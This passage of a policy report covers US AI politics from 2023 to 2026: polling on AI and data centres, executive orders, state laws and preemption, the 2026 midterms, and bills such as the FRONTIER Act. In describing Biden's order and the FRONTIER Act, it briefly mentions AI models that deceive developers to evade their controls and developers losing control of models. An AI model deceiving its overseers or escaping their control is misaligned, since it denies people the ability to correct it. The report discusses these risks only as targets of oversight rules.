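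L was unusually strong as well. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, and CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on him. In Ohio, where Sherrod Brown campaigned for the Senate against data centres, people who opposed having one nearby voted for him. So did people who thought the economy was bad, and many voters surely held both views.

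Answers about importance can also overstate how much an issue influenced the vote. The exit poll let people call as many issues crucial as they liked. And after months of hearing Brown's advertisements about data centres, a voter who chose him for other reasons may sincerely remember data centres as one of them.

An August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo (2026), offers better evidence that the issue mattered. Among those who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have lost them votes.

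They may be right, but a single survey can't establish whether people opposed data centres before they supported the Democrats. Some may have turned against data centres because the Democrats they already supported were attacking them, which is how Achen and Bartels would expect most opinions to form. Interviewing the same people before and after the issue became prominent would help, as would an experiment in which voters chose between candidates who differed only on AI.

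A small number of switchers could matter. In a group of 1,000 voters, of whom 230 call data centres crucial, if one in ten of those 230 (an invented figure) switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the Republican would lose 23 votes and the Democrat would gain 23. The margin would move by 46 votes, or 4.6 percentage points. Many seats are closer than that, and candidates rarely know in advance whether theirs will be.

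Candidates in safe seats have more to fear from primaries, in which a party's voters choose its nominee, than from general elections. Verasight found that 71% of primary voters supported significant AI regulation, compared with 50% of people who don't vote. Polls of all adults may therefore understate the pressure on these candidates to regulate AI.

### What people are worried about

Concern about AI covers several separate worries. In the October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos, the share of respondents who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% for greater economic inequality. A third saw a high risk of human extinction.

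In an April Fox News poll, 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps, the worst balance in the poll. The main worry about children in these surveys is school. Nearly two-thirds of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would make education worse.

Opponents of data centres give more local reasons. When the researchers in Talking Points Memo asked opponents to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, often water, 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, 13% distrusted AI or the industry in general, and 10% mentioned utility bills. The Times and Siena found a similar ranking, with water and the environment at 32% and distrust or dislike of AI at 18%. Electricity prices look more important in other surveys. Birnbaum lists them with water and noise as the main objections in Quinnipiac's March poll, and campaigners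 emphasised them in a year when voters were worried about the cost of living.

Fear of losing control of AI is widespread, but polls don't consistently show which party's voters are more worried. In March, Fox News found that 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, rising to 58% among Republicans and 63% among very conservative voters. In October, the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll found Democrats more worried about extinction, with 40% rating the risk as high, compared with 24% of Republicans.

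"Taking control" and "extinction" are different questions, so opinion may not have changed between March and October. Republicans may instead have changed their minds after Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". If so, the parties' voters, who had mostly agreed on the issue, may be starting to follow their leaders on it.

### The part that officials hear

Officials have responded to public opinion on AI mostly over data centres, where they have changed position quickly. By August candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from projects that their own leaders had courted for years, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Democrats had taken up the cause against data centres about a year before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced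 that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. After the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, Texas shut down its automatic permit system.

Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for a wider fear of losing jobs to AI and paying more for energy. Local people also have a say over data centres that they don't have over the training of new models. Ned Lamont, the governor of Connecticut, has pointed out that towns can use planning and zoning rules to turn a data centre down.

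A government can satisfy much of this demand without regulating AI itself. It can require data centres to pay for their own power, recycle their water and be built further from houses. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a report for the polling group Navigator Research, found that in December 2025 people's preferred approach to building more data centres was one that protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage. Such rules could remove most of the local objections and leave developers free to train and release whatever they like. Widespread bans on data centres, however, would slow developers down whatever the voters' motives, because developers need enormous amounts of computing power and would lack places to put it.

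### Does support survive a trade-off?

Most Americans still favour caution when pollsters mention China, at least in general terms. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters whether AI should be developed carefully to manage the risks or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose carefully. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an October 2026 poll by AP and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But neither question specified what caution would involve giving up, so "carefully" could mean a month of extra testing or ten years without a new model.

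Support shrinks as the proposals get tougher. The Times and Siena found 56% in favour of limits on AI data centres and 38% in favour of a total ban on building more. People also disagree about who should be in charge. In December voters split almost evenly among the technology industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). Yet *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 80% favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules when pollsters described one to them. Most people probably have no settled view on how oversight should be organised and will accept a reasonable design if offered one.

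None of these questions was about a pause or ban on *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A ban only in the United States would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so the most relevant evidence is about international agreement. Responses on that subject depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the Maryland survey, large majorities of both parties favoured working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. But when Fox News gave voters the alternative of the United States acting independently, only 51% preferred to coordinate with other countries, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently.

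## How a change of president reversed US AI policy

Many Americans were already worried about AI in 2023, and worry kept growing, but in January 2025 federal policy moved the other way. Joe Biden had set the main federal rules for advanced AI by executive order, a president's written instruction to government agencies. Donald Trump cancelled that order on the day he took office, 76 days after winning the election. This was selection, because policy changed when voters replaced the president, and it was extremely fast. But there is little sign that AI influenced many votes.

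### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It gave agencies tasks on subjects from civil rights to critical infrastructure. The provision that mattered most to leading developers gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports on "dual-use foundation models". These were large, general models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception.

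Developers had to tell the government about any such model they were training or planned to train. They also had to report who held its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), how they protected those weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous flaws. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

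Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at its maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so training would probably take several weeks.

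Congress had passed no law on any of this, so Biden used powers from older laws. He required the reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to tell Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

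The reporting rules gave the government information but no power to stop a release, so a company could report alarming test results and sell the model anyway. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. Biden had bypassed Congress, but writing regulations was still slow.

### The reversal

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order was 59th on a list of 78 items it rescinded, between one on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The text attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but mentions AI only in the list.

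Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and required officials to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or cancel any that conflicted with that aim. Where they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. The order also required an action plan within 180 days.

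The White House published the plan in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. It complained that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", objecting as much to the rules that might have followed as to the reports themselves. House Republicans had made a similar case at a hearing in April. The chair, Scott Fitzgerald, warned against officials who regulate "before they even understand what they are regulating", according to FedScoop's *House Republicans forecast 'light touch' regulatory approach to AI under Trump*. One answer to Fitzgerald is that mandatory reports were a way for the government to gain that understanding.

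Developers no longer had to report their training runs and safety tests, but the government kept much of its ability to run its own tests. Under Biden, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had set up an AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The action plan told CAISI to work with developers to evaluate leading models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Biden's order had listed largely the same risks, but developers can now refuse to take part.

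NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks also survived, though the plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change. *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the guide doesn't specifically mention misinformation. The plan was fairly strict on biosecurity. It called for requiring federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary promises.

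### Why one signature was enough

Agencies follow an executive order because they work for the president, and the next president can tell them to do the opposite without a hearing, vote or notice period. A statute is much harder to pass, but repealing it also requires going through Congress. If Congress had enacted Biden's reporting rules, Trump could have enforced them weakly but couldn't have cancelled them on his own.

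The powers Biden had used outlasted his order. Trump notified the House of the revocation in March 2025 because Biden's order had amended an existing national emergency over cyberattacks. He wrote that the emergency remained in effect. A president who takes office in January 2029 could therefore require the reports again within days and also cancel Trump's AI orders.

Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly, so the orders are useful in an emergency but unreliable for any policy that has to last for years. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety testing for a model two years away has some reason to give less weight to a rule that the next president may revoke.

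### Did voters choose this?

In a formal sense, voters chose the reversal. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and the party won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The repeal kept a published promise, as winning parties are supposed to do.

But AI barely featured in the campaign. In the only debate between Trump and Kamala Harris, the moderators asked nothing about it, and Harris mentioned it in passing as a race that America should win. The main national exit poll asked voters to choose their most important issue from democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration and foreign policy. As in 2026, AI wasn't on the list. The list reflected what pollsters expected people to care about, so the poll can't show that nobody voted on AI.

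In the formula V = L + S × D, S was close to zero for almost everyone, so people chose a president for other reasons and got his AI policy as a result. Elections can change AI policy quickly without the winner learning what voters want from AI. Harris would probably have kept Biden's order, so its fate depended on a few hundred thousand voters in the closest states, most of whom were thinking about prices or immigration.

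Opinion polls show no sign of public demand for looser rules. The thermostatic model predicts more demand for regulation after a government loosens it, and worry about AI did grow. But worry isn't the same as demand for regulation, and the polls can't separate the effect of looser rules from the effect of AI systems becoming much more capable.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

States still had their own AI laws, with nearly 100 in force by mid-2025 and almost 1,000 more proposed, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Congress can override such laws through *preemption*, because valid federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's main budget bill, and the House passed the bill.

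Microsoft and Meta treated the ban as a top priority, and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). In the Senate, its supporters changed it so that states would have to stop regulating AI to receive certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the proposal, according to Democratic senator Maria Cantwell's statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

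*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes how the ban collapsed. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the effort, offered to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and musicians. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed to these changes, then joined Cantwell in seeking to remove the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

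The margin makes opposition to preemption look broader than it was. Only hours earlier the ban had seemed likely to survive, and Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost. Many senators probably didn't want to be on record supporting an unpopular measure that was going to fail. That is still a form of adaptation, since senators worry about such votes only if they think somebody will hold the votes against them. The governors' opposition is harder to interpret because they were also defending their own powers.

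### Overriding the states without Congress

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to get preemption through Congress, this time in the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law, so the order used indirect methods:

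- The Justice Department had 30 days to create a task force whose only job was to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to broadband money left over from a federal programme for building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- Agencies had to consider making other grants conditional on states not passing or enforcing such laws.
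- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had 90 days to explain when federal law already overrides state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs".

Republicans as well as Democrats objected to the order. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that "an executive order can't block states", and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

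The administration soon missed its own deadlines. The Justice Department had its task force by January 2026, but in May the Commerce list, the FTC statement and the FCC proceeding were all stalled, according to the National Law Review. The FTC's 90-day deadline passed on 11 March. On 1 July its two commissioners voted to publish a proposal for comment.

The proposal is based on the FTC Act's ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts an AI system's answers to serve an ideology. If a state law required that distortion, the company couldn't obey both state and federal law, and federal law would override the state's. The FTC named Colorado's AI Act as an example, describing such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

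This argument depends on two doubtful steps. Colorado's 2024 law was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and a company can correct a biased hiring tool without making its output false. A policy statement also isn't a law, so a court can ignore it. Digital rights groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) argued that the FTC cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. They also warned that the FTC would become the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, violating the right to free speech.

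By then the FTC's main example was out of date, because Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had signed a replacement law on 14 May that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state acted before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

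Federal pressure may therefore have worked without a legal victory, since a lawsuit is expensive and uncertain even for a state that expects to win. But the suits may only have sped up a retreat that Colorado had already begun. Polis had signed the original law with reservations, and in August 2025, before Trump's order, the legislature had postponed it to June 2026.

### What other states passed

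California enacted a law on advanced AI, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Biden's order used and that Trump had removed from federal policy less than a year earlier. It doesn't restore the federal reports, but because it is a statute, a future governor can't repeal it alone.

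In December 2025, days after Trump's order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which also makes large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has focused on how AI is used, and since January 2026 it has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. On 1 May 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a bipartisan bill on AI in employment, consumer services and products for young people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

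New York's governor and Connecticut's legislature went ahead even though Trump's order had threatened states with lawsuits and loss of funding. All four states lean Democratic, but Republican governors such as DeSantis also defended states' right to legislate. People in states that haven't acted may benefit too, because anyone can read a safety plan that a developer publishes for California.

### The administration changes course, partly

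In early May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws, the press reported that the administration was considering requiring developers of certain advanced models to get government clearance before releasing them. Such a rule would depart sharply from the administration's own action plan and go further than Biden's order had. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, according to the National Law Review.

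Trump's September agreement with the industry was much weaker. On the 29th, after a summer of serious AI incidents and five weeks before the midterms, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. External auditing goes beyond the reports Biden required. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could drop its promises even more easily than Trump dropped Biden's order.

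Whether this counts as adaptation depends on the motive. The timing suggests that the election mattered, and polls had shown for months that voters wanted stricter rules. But Trump can't run for president again, so voters could punish him only through his party's candidates. The talk of vetting also followed directly from what a new model could do. Even an administration that didn't care about polls might have responded the same way to a tool that could break into government computers.

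### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of state rules cost a lot to follow, especially for start-ups, which can't afford large legal departments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" how his company would comply with so many, as Brown and O'Brien report. The argument is strongest for rules on developing models, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. One large state can therefore in effect set policy for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, told a panel in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, according to Broadband Breakfast.

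Opponents mostly object to removing state protections without replacing them with federal ones. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the 2025 ban would have offered "nothing in return at the federal level". Blackburn said that states had protected children and performers online while Congress had failed to legislate.

Their objection also fits much of the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress from March. Under it, states could not regulate AI development, or penalise developers when somebody else uses their models to break the law. Congress would create no new body to write AI rules. Security agencies would study advanced models and consult the companies, but the framework doesn't propose requiring developers to test their models. States would keep their general consumer and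 child protection laws, and their zoning powers over data centres. Voters could therefore still oppose a data centre through their state, but they couldn't use state law to demand safer models from developers.

One compromise under discussion would make the federal rule a minimum, so states could still pass stricter laws. This would address the complaint about lost protection but give companies much less of the uniformity they want. The disagreement is partly about how strict the rules should be, so a more precise definition of preemption won't settle it.

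State laws also give voters more chances to act. Legislatures meet at different times, and supporters of a rule can try to pass it in a state with a sympathetic majority without waiting for one in Congress. A good federal statute would be better than a dozen mediocre state laws because it would cover every developer and survive a change of president. But a weak federal statute that overrode state laws would be just as hard to remove, and voters who wanted stricter rules would have to get them through Congress.

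## The 2026 US midterm elections and what the new Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 3 December they had 260 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1990, as Yoon reported in *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory* (2026). Republicans had 173, and Louisiana was due to settle the last two in run-offs on 12 December. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). They took nine of those from Republicans, their biggest Senate gain since 1958.

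Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans. Gooding (2026), in *Map shows Democratic governors' dramatic surge amid GOP wipeout*, lists Georgia, Iowa, Nevada, Ohio and Texas. Alaska, the sixth, came later and brought the party's total to 30, according to CBS News' *Alaska elects Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, the first Democrat governor since 1998*. Democrats gained full control of the state government in six more states. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect those states to move faster on AI than Congress.

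### Where AI was a campaign issue

Data centres were most prominent as a campaign issue in Texas and Ohio, where developers have built many of them. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, after Brown's allies attacked Husted for voting to give data centre developers tax breaks. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after attacking him over data centres.

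Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado's closely divided 8th District after running on his record of supporting AI laws in the state legislature, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). His campaign was unusual because it was about regulating AI itself. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and the stricter bill its governor vetoed, also ran for the House, in San Francisco. But the city would have elected a Democrat whatever the candidates thought of AI, so his race provides little evidence about swing voters.

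Georgia is a weaker example. Data centres were an issue there in 2025, when Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices. But the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats capture governorships in Texas and other GOP-controlled states* (2026) describes a governor's race about healthcare, a billionaire's fortune and Keisha Lance Bottoms's record as mayor of Atlanta.

### Did AI move votes?

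The best evidence that it did is the August survey that linked opposition to local data centres with plans to vote Democratic. The link held for the Senate as well as the House. Among opponents in states with a Senate race, 47% planned to vote for the Democrat and 28% for the Republican, according to Talking Points Memo. The survey doesn't show which opinion came first, and it was taken more than two months before the election, so it recorded only how people planned to vote.

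Democrats would probably have won even if AI had not been an issue. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War. Democrats won 215 seats in 2024, so they gained at least 45 in 2026, compared with about 40 in 2018 and the Republicans' 63 in 2010. In 2006, the previous midterm under a second-term Republican president, they also took six governorships, and AI was not a campaign issue then. Voters in 2026 had many grievances besides AI. Yoon reports anger in the Midwest about tariffs, diesel prices, the war with Iran, immigration raids and corruption.

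If data centres had been a major cause, the swing to the Democrats should have been largest where the issue was most prominent. The table compares Donald Trump's lead in 2024 with the Democratic lead for governor in 2026, using election-night counts from The Rio Times' *Democrats Flip Four State Governorships*.

| State | Trump's lead, 2024 (points) | Democratic lead for governor, 2026 (points) | Swing (points) |
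|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 13.2 | 10.8 | 24.0 |
| Texas | 13.7 | 6.8 | 20.5 |
| Ohio | 11.2 | 7.1 | 18.3 |
| Georgia | 2.2 | 8.4 | 10.6 |

Iowa swung furthest, but neither Nazzaro and Frazin nor Miller and colleagues mention it in their accounts of the backlash. Tariffs and diesel prices are an obvious explanation in a farming state. The comparison is crude, because candidates matter a lot in races for governor and Iowa also has large data centres, but it doesn't support the idea that data centres decided the results in Texas or Ohio.

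It also can't rule out a smaller effect across the whole country. If the Republicans' ties to the AI industry had cost them two points everywhere, comparing states would not reveal the loss, but it would have decided some seats. In southern Minnesota, about 320 votes out of more than 320,000 separated the candidates, so almost any issue could have made the difference.

What politicians believe may matter more for what happens next. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that AI and data centres were a factor and that the message "beat China" had failed where the party needed it. Her view carries some weight because it is awkward for her side. Democrats who want to regulate the industry, and campaign groups that raise money for that cause, have a reason to claim a mandate. Adam Kovacevich called such claims "wish-casting", but he runs the technology policy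 group Chamber of Progress and has the opposite incentive.

Trump has shown little sign of drawing the same lesson as Joynes. Days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, according to Talking Points Memo.

### Texas: adaptation, then selection

Abbott had courted data centres until August 2026, when he announced a halt to new permits less than three months before the election. If the halt had become policy, voters would have changed policy without replacing anyone.

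But the state kept issuing some permits. Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only", and the charge was easy to believe because Abbott had recently argued the opposite. A politician who changes position under pressure has little reason to do more than voters can check. Public Citizen checked in this case, but safety tests inside an AI company are harder to check than building permits.

Texas voters then replaced Abbott with Hinojosa, who led by 52.7% to 45.9% with about nine-tenths of the vote counted. She has promised a moratorium on building data centres and takes office in January 2027, five months after Abbott's announcement. A governor can direct state agencies, but a moratorium that outlasts her would probably need a statute. The Texas legislature meets for 140 days every two years, so a bill that fails in 2027 must wait until 2029 unless she calls a special session.

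Brendan Steinhauser, the former Republican campaign manager, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Abbott might have done better if he had changed course on data centres earlier and more convincingly, but he was reluctant to say Abbott would have won. Republicans lost almost every statewide race in Texas, which suggests that the causes went well beyond Abbott's record on data centres. Texans may therefore have changed data centre policy while voting mainly on other issues, much as Americans changed federal AI policy in 2024.

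If Texas imposed a moratorium, developers could build in other states unless governors there imposed one too. Alaska's new governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, campaigned for a moratorium that would last until the legislature passes rules for data centres.

### The missing votes

A bill needs a majority in each chamber, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end a *filibuster*, a tactic that blocks a vote by prolonging debate. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

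| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

(These figures assume that every member votes and no Democrat defects. If Democrats won both Louisiana run-offs, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto.)

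The veto is a bigger obstacle than the filibuster. If Trump were willing to sign a bill, four Republican senators would probably vote for it. If he vetoed it, Democrats would need a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and about a sixth of those in the House to override him. They could abolish the filibuster by a simple majority, but they would still need those votes. According to The Rio Times, Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but later said he might work with Democrats on healthcare.

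Republicans sometimes break with the White House on AI. In 2025, all but one of their senators voted to remove the ban on state AI laws. But that vote imposed no requirements on AI companies. Overriding a veto would require Republicans to defy their own president in order to regulate an industry he supports.

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, more than 26 months after the midterms. In that time, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 14-fold if it doubled every seven months, or about 100-fold if it doubled every four months. The House elected in 2026 will not work with another president unless Trump leaves early, because its term ends on 3 January 2029. Democrats would have to win the presidency and keep the House in 2028 to pass the laws that Trump had vetoed.

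### What Congress can do anyway

From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and use subpoenas to compel testimony or documents. This lets Congress get some of the information that Biden's order once required developers to report to the government.

Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five leading AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The request covers cases of *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The companies are not legally required to comply.

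Refusing a congressional subpoena is risky, but enforcing one can be slow. The House can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to Trump. If the House sues instead, the case can take years. Companies often cooperate anyway because they don't want to look as if they're hiding something. Even if a subpoena revealed that a model was dangerous, it wouldn't let Congress order the company to stop using it.

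Democrats also haven't agreed on who should lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, their nominee for speaker, had declined to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own powers, according to Lau and colleagues. AI safety will compete for hearing time with surveillance, chip sales to China and the industry's ties to the White House.

The new majority can also refuse to pass bills. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, but according to the National Law Review, that is now much less likely. The state rules that developers already face are therefore more likely to survive, which may be the election's most important immediate effect on them. The administration can still sue the states until January 2029.

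Congress can also attach a *rider*, a provision on a different subject, to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. The president can't veto the rider alone, so to reject it he would have to reject the military's budget too. In November 2026 Jeffries and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, both supported using that year's defence bill to restrict exports of AI chips. Riders work best for measures that already have some Republican support, because the bill carrying them still needs 60 votes in the Senate.

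### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. They drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

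The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden's order used. Larger companies have more duties, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lays out:

- All these developers would publish a report on the abilities and risks of each new model by the time they release it, and would report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
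- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety plan. An outside auditor would check each year whether they followed it.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, they would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures were good enough.

The verification requirement could add a lot to the audits, because a company can follow a bad plan perfectly. But its test is loose, since safety measures pass if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure cancer could therefore justify a very large risk.

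The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the secretary makes a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Of the proposals for 2027 described here, this comes closest to a pause, though it would apply to one developer at a time and only in an emergency.

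Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if it hurt nobody. They would also have to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm, but that the government can act only on large events.

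The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Gradual loss of control might never produce such an incident, and the emergency power would then be useless against it.

The bill would also bar every other federal official from restricting a model for imminent catastrophic risk, so no other agency could step in if a Commerce Secretary who favoured the industry declined to act. The Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

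The department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the main rules. Developers already large enough to qualify would have a year to publish safety plans and hire auditors. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, those duties would apply by July 2028. If a new president signed it on 20 January 2029, they would apply by January 2030, more than three years after the midterms.

The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, it expires and would have to be reintroduced.

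Trahan is already rewriting it. The July version would stop states from adding their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk reports, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November she published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also require companies to disclose and audit *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

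The House can pass her version without him. But the changes that make it attractive to safety advocates also make it harder to find four Republican senators who will support it, let alone persuade Trump to sign it.

### Other bills, and what they would address

Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before a model's release, and mandatory incident reports. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audits would instead follow an annual schedule.

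Some Republicans also want incident reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* covers AI that speeds up the development of more capable AI, if the developer believes this could seriously affect national security or public safety. These reports would be useful to Congress because its main problem is time.

Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would instead let people sue a developer when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. The threat of paying damages could make developers more careful. But compensation comes after the harm, so it is a poor remedy for an irreversible loss of control.

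Proposals about data centres deal with different problems:

| Proposal | Loss of control | Local costs of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if one incident could be catastrophic | No |
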